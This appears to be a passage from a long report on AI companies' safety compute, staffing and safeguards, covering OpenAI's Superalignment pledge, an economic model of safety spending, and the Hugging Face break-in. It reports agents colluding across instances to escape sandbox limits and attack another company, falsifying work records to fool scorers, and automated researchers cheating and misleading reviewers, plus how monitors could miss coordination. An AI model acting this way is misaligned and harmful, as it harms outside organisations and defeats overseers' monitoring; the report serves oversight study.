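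This testimony is anonymous, and any research team can be expected to think it deserves more chips, but there are reasons to find it credible. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources also disagreed about timing, which suggests they had not rehearsed a story. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. One said the team had faced them from the beginning. None of the sources thought the team had received its 20%. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

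Sutskever did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. If so, the company's public commitment depended in practice on his influence.

US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. In a letter later in 2024, OpenAI replied that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it continued to uphold it. The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its main research bet but also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it is doubtful that OpenAI owed the full 20% to this one team.

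The letter changed the promise in other ways, though. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, but the letter said it was for "AI safety", which could include filtering an ordinary chatbot's answers. The letter also replaced the four-year term with "a multi-year period". OpenAI gave no figure for what it had delivered so far. The original four years end in July 2027, so on the back-loaded reading the company could still keep its word, and critics cannot prove that it has already broken the literal pledge. They have a much stronger case that OpenAI refused a team it had presented as central to the effort the resources to do its work.

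### Terms of a checkable pledge

The dispute over Superalignment would have been much shorter if OpenAI had specified the total used to calculate the team's share of compute, the period it covered, the priority of safety jobs in the queue for chips, and the person responsible.

If a company promises safety work a share of "all the chip-hours we use for research", the amount grows with the company, whereas a share of "compute secured to date" stays fixed. The measure also has to account for chip quality, since an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one. The share should be measured over a short period, because a company that promises an annual average can withhold chips during a busy spring and provide them in December, after the model that needed testing has gone on sale.

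Priority is easy to overlook because a team's total compute doesn't show it. A safety team that is entitled to 10% of the chips, but only when no product launch needs them, might receive its full 10% over a quarter in scattered nights and weekends and never have a thousand chips for the two weeks that an important experiment requires. Giving safety jobs precedence would solve this, but it would mean interrupting some expensive training runs. A company that isn't willing to do that should say so when it promises the compute.

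The person responsible would have to approve and explain any refusal. In Kahn's account, one executive delivered the refusals and several others helped decide on them, so the team had no obvious person to hold to the pledge.

A pledge with all four terms could be as short as this: "In every quarter of 2027, at least 10% of the chip-hours we use for research will go to safety work. Up to that share, safety jobs take priority over product launches. The head of research will report the total, and every refusal, to the board." Anthropic's July figure has a denominator and a period, but it is a measurement, not a commitment. Chen's statement has no starting share or period, and the summary of his interview doesn't describe how OpenAI decides what counts as safety work.

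### Taking compute from customers or from research

Any compute that goes to safety has to come from somewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this as an economic problem for a single AI company under a regulator. The company divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and a share *i* for customers:

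x + s + i = 1

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the following pace:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here *K* is the company's total compute, so *xK* is the amount that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is the research productivity of a model at capability *F*. Gan makes it grow tenfold over the period because better models speed up research on their successors. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. With ε = 0.5, halving the research share cuts the pace by about 29%, because the square root of one half is about 0.71.

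In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

Suppose the company now doubles safety's share to 10% and takes the extra five points from capability research. The research share falls from 50% to 45%, and the pace is multiplied by

(45/50)^0.5 = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

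So a tenth less compute slows research by only about 5%. It lengthens the takeoff by an even smaller proportion, from 18 months to about 18.6 by Gan's formulas, because the slowed company owns more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Doubling safety compute less than doubles what safety researchers learn. Gan assumes that half of their learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute, such as what they find out by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling safety compute from the reference share therefore multiplies the rate of learning by 0.5 + 0.5√2, or about 1.21.

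Safety knowledge, *S*, accumulates over time and multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). The table applies these formulas to the five-point increase from either source. The reference shares are Gan's, and the other figures are calculated from the model.

| | Full speed | Five points from capability research | Five points from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research / safety / customers | 50 / 5 / 45 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
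| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 18.6 months | 18 months |
| Danger at the endpoint, compared with having no safety knowledge | 21% | 14% | 15% |
| Cost to customers | none | better models arrive later | 5.7% of services during takeoff |

Taking the compute from either source lowers the danger at the endpoint by more than a quarter. The reduction is slightly larger if the compute comes from research, because knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. But slower progress also means more months spent running each dangerous model. Gan's model includes this as a risk that accrues with time, separate from the risk of each step up in capability, which doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

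Whether taking extra safety compute from customers or from capability research sacrifices less depends mainly on whether the research chips can serve customers after the takeoff. If they all can, the customers' share of compute rises from 45% to 95%, and each month of delay postpones that increase. If the chips are unsuitable, customers lose much less by waiting. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that it might one day hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so the second case is plausible. Gan puts the break-even point at a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff. If the share would be higher than that, taking the extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less. If it would be lower, it is better to take some from capability research.

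These thresholds depend on the assumptions. A percentage point of compute is a smaller fraction of a large research budget than of a small one, so cutting it delays research less. Gan calculates that if research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better source of compute for safety, even when customers could use every chip it frees. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in its 2026 accounts went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the compute should come from research. However, Tom's Hardware's lower estimate for training, research and internal use was about 66% of the total. Subtracting roughly four points for safety leaves 62%, which is below the 64% threshold and would reverse the conclusion.

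In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75% at full speed. Gan then lets the regulator impose a loss on customers equal to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of service. If the company puts the freed resources into safety research, with more of them used early on, the probability falls to 51%. Early research helps more because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all the danger that follows. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

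If the regulator is willing to ask for a larger sacrifice, the case for taking compute from capability research gets stronger, because each unit of compute is worth more to customers when they have less left. Once the permitted sacrifice reaches 34.5% of takeoff services, taking compute from capability research loses less than taking it from customers, no matter how many of the research chips customers could later use.

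### What the model assumes

Gan takes the 75% starting probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan describes the whole exercise as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

Gan also has to assume how productive safety research is, and sets it so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This is another judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Anyone who believes that a year of safety research would achieve little should expect a much smaller improvement than the fall to 51%, and the model can't be used to test that belief because its results depend on the assumed productivity.

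Of the five steps from promise to decision, Gan's equations model the delivery of compute carefully and assume the other four succeed. In the model, safety compute produces knowledge, and knowledge reduces the danger. No experiment fails outright, no finished monitor goes unused, and no manager overrules a warning. The company also has no private aims and follows the regulator's allocation exactly. If only half of the extra learning in the five-point example ended up in a working safeguard, doubling safety's compute would raise useful learning by about a tenth, rather than the fifth the model predicts.

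The comparison between the two sources is more robust than the probabilities, but it also depends on how well compute turns into knowledge. Gan finds that when much of the progress in safety happens without dedicated compute, extra compute adds relatively little, and slowing research becomes more attractive because it allows more time for learning that doesn't need that compute. A company that uses its safety compute badly but learns from experience with its models may therefore gain more from slowing down than from a larger safety budget. Dierickx and Cool similarly argue that some know-how takes time to build, however much a company spends.

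### Work that serves both purposes

To calculate any of these shares, someone has to decide which jobs count as safety work, and many jobs are hard to classify. When OpenAI trains its models to stop safely if a task turns out to be broken, it reduces the risk of another break-in and also gets a more dependable product. Alignment work in general has both kinds of benefit, since a model that behaves as intended is easier to sell.

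The counting rule can therefore affect safety's reported share more than the allocation does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses 6 units of research compute purely for safety, 10 for work that helps safety and capability equally, and 84 purely for capability. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts none of the mixed work, safety's share is 6%. A rival with the same allocation could truthfully report 11% by counting half of the mixed work, or 16%, almost three times as high, by counting all of it. Anthropic's rule gives the lowest share of the three, which makes its figure more trustworthy. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method.

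The effect of a given safety share also depends on how much safety work advances capability. Gan's basic pace equation assumes it contributes nothing. A simple variation on the model instead assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability half as much as a unit of capability research, though that fraction is arbitrary. Moving five percentage points of compute from research to safety would then slow progress by about 2.4%, not 5%. Taking the same five points from serving customers would speed progress up by about 2.4%. In that case, a company could double its safety share, report it accurately, and reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it otherwise would. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the extra work improves safety.

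The share of compute spent on safety can understate a company's safety work. Anthropic points out, according to Business Today, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. A small group that spends months reading a model's reasoning and thinking about how it might deceive them could be doing the company's most useful safety work while using very little compute. The share can also overstate safety work. If a company doubled its number of AI agents and monitored them all as before, it would roughly double its monitoring compute. Its safety share might rise, even though it would have twice as many agents and each would be no safer.

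The share of compute that goes to safety is a poor guide to how safe a company is, or to which of two companies takes safety more seriously. But if a company measures its share by the same rule every month, even an imperfect one, the results can still show whether safety teams lose compute whenever a launch approaches.

### Minimum shares

Several proposals would require a minimum share for safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because budgets include salaries and the proposal also covers ethical use. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed using its measurements to reserve resources for safety and to limit the compute available to AI research agents.

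The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It would combine them with limits on which models a company may use for research and with a monthly ceiling on risk. Together, the two minimums cap the share left for capability research. If customers must get at least 60% of compute and safety at least 15% (invented figures), capability research can have no more than 25%. That is half of its share in Gan's reference case, and would delay the end of the takeoff by about four months. The company can keep earning money from its chips while it slows down.

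Gan's results give some support to simple rules of this kind. In the cases Gan tested, committing to a constant share before knowing how productive safety research would be did almost as well as choosing the best constant share once that was known. Uncertainty about productivity therefore seems a weaker reason to adjust the share as evidence comes in. The exception was safety work that also advances capability, because then the regulator can't tell in advance what would be lost by requiring a given share. If the minimum does vary, the argument for spending early is a reason to start it high.

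Some parts of these rules would be easier to enforce than others. According to studies Gan cites, outsiders can detect and count compute, and cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and a legal minimum would give companies a reason to label doubtful jobs as safety work. Even the distinction between training and running a model is becoming less useful. Anthropic's internal agents do research by running a finished model, and from outside, the chips might look much as they do when the model answers a customer.

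To check that a company gives safety a minimum share of its compute, someone would need access to its job records and the freedom to question how staff had labelled the jobs. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor measures such as its compute split, with access to data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have.

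## Safety staff: numbers, expertise and turnover

Safety compute is of little use without people who know what to run on it, and companies publish even less about their safety staff than about their chips. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked four frontier AI companies how many staff worked on safety, and none gave her a figure. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate.

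### Counting people

Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, as Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4%.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, according to Mint's version of the column. Its count included temporary fellows, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are often outsiders paid for reporting flaws. Including these people would make the count too high, but the firm would also have missed anyone whose safety work left no public trace.

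OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing AI risks. xAI did not reply.

The companies have a point. Soon after the count, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more than all the safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company. A LinkedIn search would probably have missed most of them, because people rarely update their profiles for a temporary job. But if a company says safety is part of everyone's work and gives no number, nobody can check the claim.

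Even a large error would leave safety staff in the minority. If Glass.ai found only a third of them, the true share would be about 10%. But the count is much too rough to rank the companies, and it can't show whether 373 people are enough. Olson mentions that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the moral guidelines for its Claude models, and that a core team of about a dozen did most of the protein-folding work at DeepMind that led to a Nobel Prize. She offers both as signs of how few people do the work that companies boast about, but the second also shows that a dozen good people can achieve a lot.

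### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), by Lennart Finke, instead counts what the companies publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety if its probability for that category rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

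The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, given Anthropic's reputation. In a forum cross-post of the study, Finke added that the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and called the link between the measurement and the real question dubious.

The commenters there found bigger problems. Anthropic publishes some of its alignment research on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched, so its share is too low. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with language models, which lowers its share too. All three companies keep secret most of the research that improves their best models, which makes every share look higher than it is. These errors differ by company and run in opposite directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

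The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying a single title could move a year's share by about 17 percentage points. As with compute, safety's share can also fall just because the total has grown. Finke suggests this may have happened at Anthropic as its product staff began to publish more.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

Anthropic replied to Olson that safety is "not siloed into one function", which assumes that a separate safety team is worse. A separate team does see problems late and has to persuade others to use its findings. But it can work on questions that don't matter to the next product, its leader can argue for chips and staff, and outsiders can ask what happened to it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had all these advantages and was still short of compute.

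Safety staff who sit in a product or training team know its system well and can often fix a fault without asking anyone. But they report to a manager who has to ship something, and their safety work is the easiest thing to postpone when a deadline approaches. If all safety staff were placed this way, Repenning and Sterman's capability trap would operate inside every team at once, and it would be harder to see because no single budget or headcount would fall.

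When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Some of the remaining staff did move to teams where they could work on similar projects, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. But outsiders could no longer see how much of the work continued, and there was no longer a team to ask for the compute OpenAI had promised it.

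Anthropic describes a mixed approach in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models train in reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with rules for awarding points. Many staff build these environments, and central teams check their quality. By spring 2026, staff were building environments faster than the central teams could check them, partly because a person had to rule on every environment that the automatic system flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. The builders tested and repaired their own environments while the central teams rebuilt the checks, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before returning to training.

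During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use. An embedded team might have repaired those environments sooner, but it would have had little reason to stop work for a month to look for them. The central teams could not have repaired them all without help from the people who wrote them.

### Why twice the staff is not twice the safety

New researchers, like Penrose's new managers, take up experienced colleagues' time before they are much use. Take a team of ten experienced researchers who each produce one unit of work a month (all the numbers here are invented). Ten newcomers join. For the first three months, each of them produces 0.3 units and takes up 0.4 of an experienced person's time:

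10 − (10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.3) = 9

The team has doubled from ten people to twenty, but its output has fallen by a tenth. Once everyone is trained, output could reach 20, minus what the larger group loses to coordination. The number of pairs who might need to talk to each other has risen from 45 to 190.

Companies can reduce the shortage of safety experts by hiring non-experts and training them. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong background in machine learning but no safety experience. This makes the pool of candidates much larger, but the existing experts, who are already scarce, have to do more training.

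Restricted access to models can also slow safety research. As part of its security work, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. These measures are good defences against theft, but they probably also make newly hired safety researchers wait longer to study the models that matter most.

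Meanwhile, the amount of work to check keeps growing. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a company doubled its code reviewers while output per engineer grew this much, each reviewer would have more than 22 times as much to read, even with no new engineers. In practice, AI systems do much of the reading, but somebody still has to check that they do it well.

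### Anthropic's two reassignments

Anthropic moved large groups of existing staff into safety work twice in 2026. It disclosed the first move on August 31, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, but most of the work came earlier. In early April, the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers temporarily switched to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

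Anthropic says that, besides cutting access to the weights, the effort set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. The staff time thus produced safety measures that are in use. The work is close to what product engineers do anyway, which may be why the teams finished within a few months.

The company has not disclosed the exit criteria, how many accounts lost access, or who maintains the new defences now that most of the engineers have gone back. It does say that the largest gap was in evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in an outside firm's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in them. If so, another 150 engineers on the same tasks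 would not have prevented them.

As an experiment, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn points by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad. The company concludes that its spring clean-up is a major reason its products behave better. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments cause harm. But Anthropic chose those 80 because they were flawed, and a normal training run with weaker checks would contain far fewer flawed ones, so the result can't show how much harm the clean-up prevented. Anthropic also does not say that the 150 product engineers had any part in this work.

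In the second reassignment, the November transfer, more than 100 people were to join the dozens already working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Those moving are technical employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, and Mathur reports that they include some senior team leaders.

A hundred people would be at most 2% of Anthropic's workforce. The company had $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies at least 5,000 employees. The hundred may matter out of proportion to their number, because they have the absorptive capacity that new recruits lack. Their old teams will also miss them more than they would miss new recruits, although the delay to the next training run probably made them easier to spare.

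By early December, Anthropic had not said how long the reassigned staff would stay, how large the teams they joined were, or what they had produced, though it was too early for most results. The announcement did not attribute the 18,000 fixed vulnerabilities to them, and Amodei said such numbers were typical of what AI now finds across the industry.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that this kind of effort is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Amodei believes that good operations and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic has not explained why the same would hold for much more capable ones. If he is right, transfers will help much more with tasks that engineers already know how to do, such as closing a network port, than with alignment problems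 that nobody knows how to solve.

### What departures take away

When safety staff leave instead of moving to another part of the company, the whole company loses their knowledge. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work), and that only about 16 were still at OpenAI by August 2024. The count is his own and excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, and he could only guess why his colleagues left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

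The departures also disrupted projects. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for outside research on superalignment. Transformer found that only three of them still worked at the company by May 2024. In August, Goldman's list of departures included one of those three, Collin Burns. Researchers who won grants might have found almost nobody left who had helped set up the programme.

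Much of the general expertise stayed in the field, so for the public the departures were partly a transfer rather than a loss. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both took safety research roles at Anthropic. By late 2025 Leike was leading alignment science there, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

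But their knowledge of how OpenAI's own models tended to fail was less useful at another company. Their standing within OpenAI could not move with them, and standing is even harder to replace than knowledge. If Kahn's sources were right that only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over compute, hiring two excellent junior researchers would not have made up for losing him.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned. He wrote in his farewell note that it was hard to let the company's values govern its actions, under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The reported remarks are too general to check against any particular decision. According to Scripps News, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week with a more specific complaint, that advertising in ChatGPT would reward the company for keeping users hooked.

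Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a dire warning about where the technology was heading. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. A departure can therefore weaken a company's safety work while increasing outside pressure to do more of it.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had worked on safety and alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,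 it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigated the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which "was my job", The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

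OpenAI gave no more specific reason, Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to help outside investigators handles sensitive information all the time, and the company may see a leak in what the employee considers ordinary work. OpenAI had done something similar in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

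The dismissals did harm even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. METR lost the person who knew its investigation best from the inside, just as OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outsiders. Her prediction is hard to test but plausible, since employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules have good reason to avoid all of them.

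Public resignations are a poor guide to overall staffing because new hires get less publicity. A safety team could lose ten well-known people and recruit thirty others. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings, which could show what kinds of staff they are looking for, but not whether they filled the jobs. Companies could show how their safety staffing is changing by publishing how many safety staff join, leave and move to other work each quarter.

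### Can AI do the research instead?

A company short of experienced researchers might give some of their work to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at or with Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner is another of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. They built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

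Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on several safety tests, whose questions the agents never saw, and shared the result with all five. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

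For each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests scores 40%, but one that closes 60% on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 40%. This prevents an agent from scoring well by fixing only the easy parts of a failure.

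The agents' top method also beat the untrained model on all ten failures in a test that no agent had been told about. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude the chips and the work of building the tests.

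Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The human volunteers never saw how their ideas scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. For each failure, the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas. An idea that failed one test scored zero, which hurt the humans more because the agents could fix the problem and try again. The volunteers also had an average of only 2.5 years in AI safety, so the best researchers at the big companies might have done better.

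A second comparison is harder to explain away: some agents started from one of the human ideas and could revise it freely, yet they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A shortage of human ideas may no longer be what limits work on failures that researchers can already measure well.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its method, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

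All of this depends on good tests, which people have to build. When the agents trained against a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others, so each failure needs several tests, and there are none for failures that nobody has noticed yet. The study also produced 1,601 methods. Checking each for an hour would take one person about 40 working weeks, so the researchers used AI monitors instead. The monitors caught cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some had tried to mislead the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks as cheating.

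Other kinds of safety research are much harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, and that AI agents' work on them may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. A large supply of convincing but mistaken research would hide gaps that would be visible if the company simply had too few researchers.

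For now, AI labour seems to ease the staff shortage on problems where progress can be measured well, and to shift the shortage towards building tests and checking results. Adding reviewers will not be enough if they often make mistakes. In Anthropic's review of its training environments, automatic monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

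## From research results to safeguards in use

Turning a successful safety method into a safeguard requires more work. Someone has to show that it works on the newest models, pay to run it at full scale, take charge of it, build it into the systems that train and test models, and repair it as those systems change. Someone also has to switch it on for the company's own experiments, where the newest models run first. Any of this work can go undone for years, even while other researchers cite the paper that introduced the method.

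The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case. OpenAI had already developed and used most of the safeguards that might have stopped its agents, so little of what went wrong was due to a lack of research.

### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes tests of how well new models could attack software. The company had turned off its classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, because blocking a model's attacks would hide what it could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. No monitor read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The only remaining safeguards were the sandbox, its network limits and a conventional cybersecurity tool.

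| Safeguard | Use before the incident | In the evaluations | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Customer products | Off on purpose | Still off for tests of full ability, with stronger isolation |
| Standing instructions and auto-review | Customer products | Absent | OpenAI sets prompt and review conditions before a workload restarts |
| Reasoning monitors | Many frontier training runs, most internal coding agents | Absent | Compulsory for the most capable models when they train or take tests with tools |
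| Sandbox and network limits | Research systems | Running, but with flaws nobody had found | Several independent layers, less internet access |
| Cybersecurity tool | Research systems | Running, and raised alerts | More sensors and tripwires |

This account comes mostly from OpenAI, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards worked, as Greenblatt (2026) explained in a summary with the same title.

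### Who was supposed to act

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. A month later, the cybersecurity tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

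That advice, given on June 27, is easier to defend than it sounds, because scanning a network is roughly what one expects from a model in a hacking test. The message board should have looked stranger than the scanning, since these agents were supposed to be working alone.

The agents' heavy use knocked the service offline, and on July 5 responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and reported one to the developer. Cyber evaluations restarted on July 7. By July 8 the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

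The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, even though OpenAI's incident responders had identified it eight days earlier. This lapse is harder to excuse than a distant research team forgetting to pass something on, because the information had already reached the incident response staff.

The July repair of the service was quick and looks like competent security work, but it did not explain why agents with separate tasks were cooperating to get around their limits. That was an alignment question, and apparently nobody on the response was responsible for investigating it. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI began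 the investigation that connected its agents to the attack only after another alert on July 19.

OpenAI's remedy is to extend its incident response plan to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can pause a run or approve its restart. Much of this was unfinished when the report came out in August. The reasoning monitors were already paging staff, but OpenAI was still developing two items that the report lists under "Changes made", an escalation framework and a tool for halting every evaluation of a given type at once.

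### Proof and price

OpenAI had evidence for its reasoning monitors well before July. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published seven months before the incident, reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. It also introduced tests of how the effectiveness of monitoring changes as models get more training and more compute to think with. Such tests are necessary because evidence from one model may not hold for the next.

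Wijk and colleagues saw a hint of how that might happen. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents put false entries in the records of their own work. These entries were all small and easy to notice, and most were meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A more capable model might falsify its records more convincingly.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter worried that coordination between agents might not show up in any single transcript. A staff member handling alerts from hundreds of agents could then receive all the right ones and still not understand what was happening. This is speculation about future systems, but the June 27 alert went wrong in much the same way.

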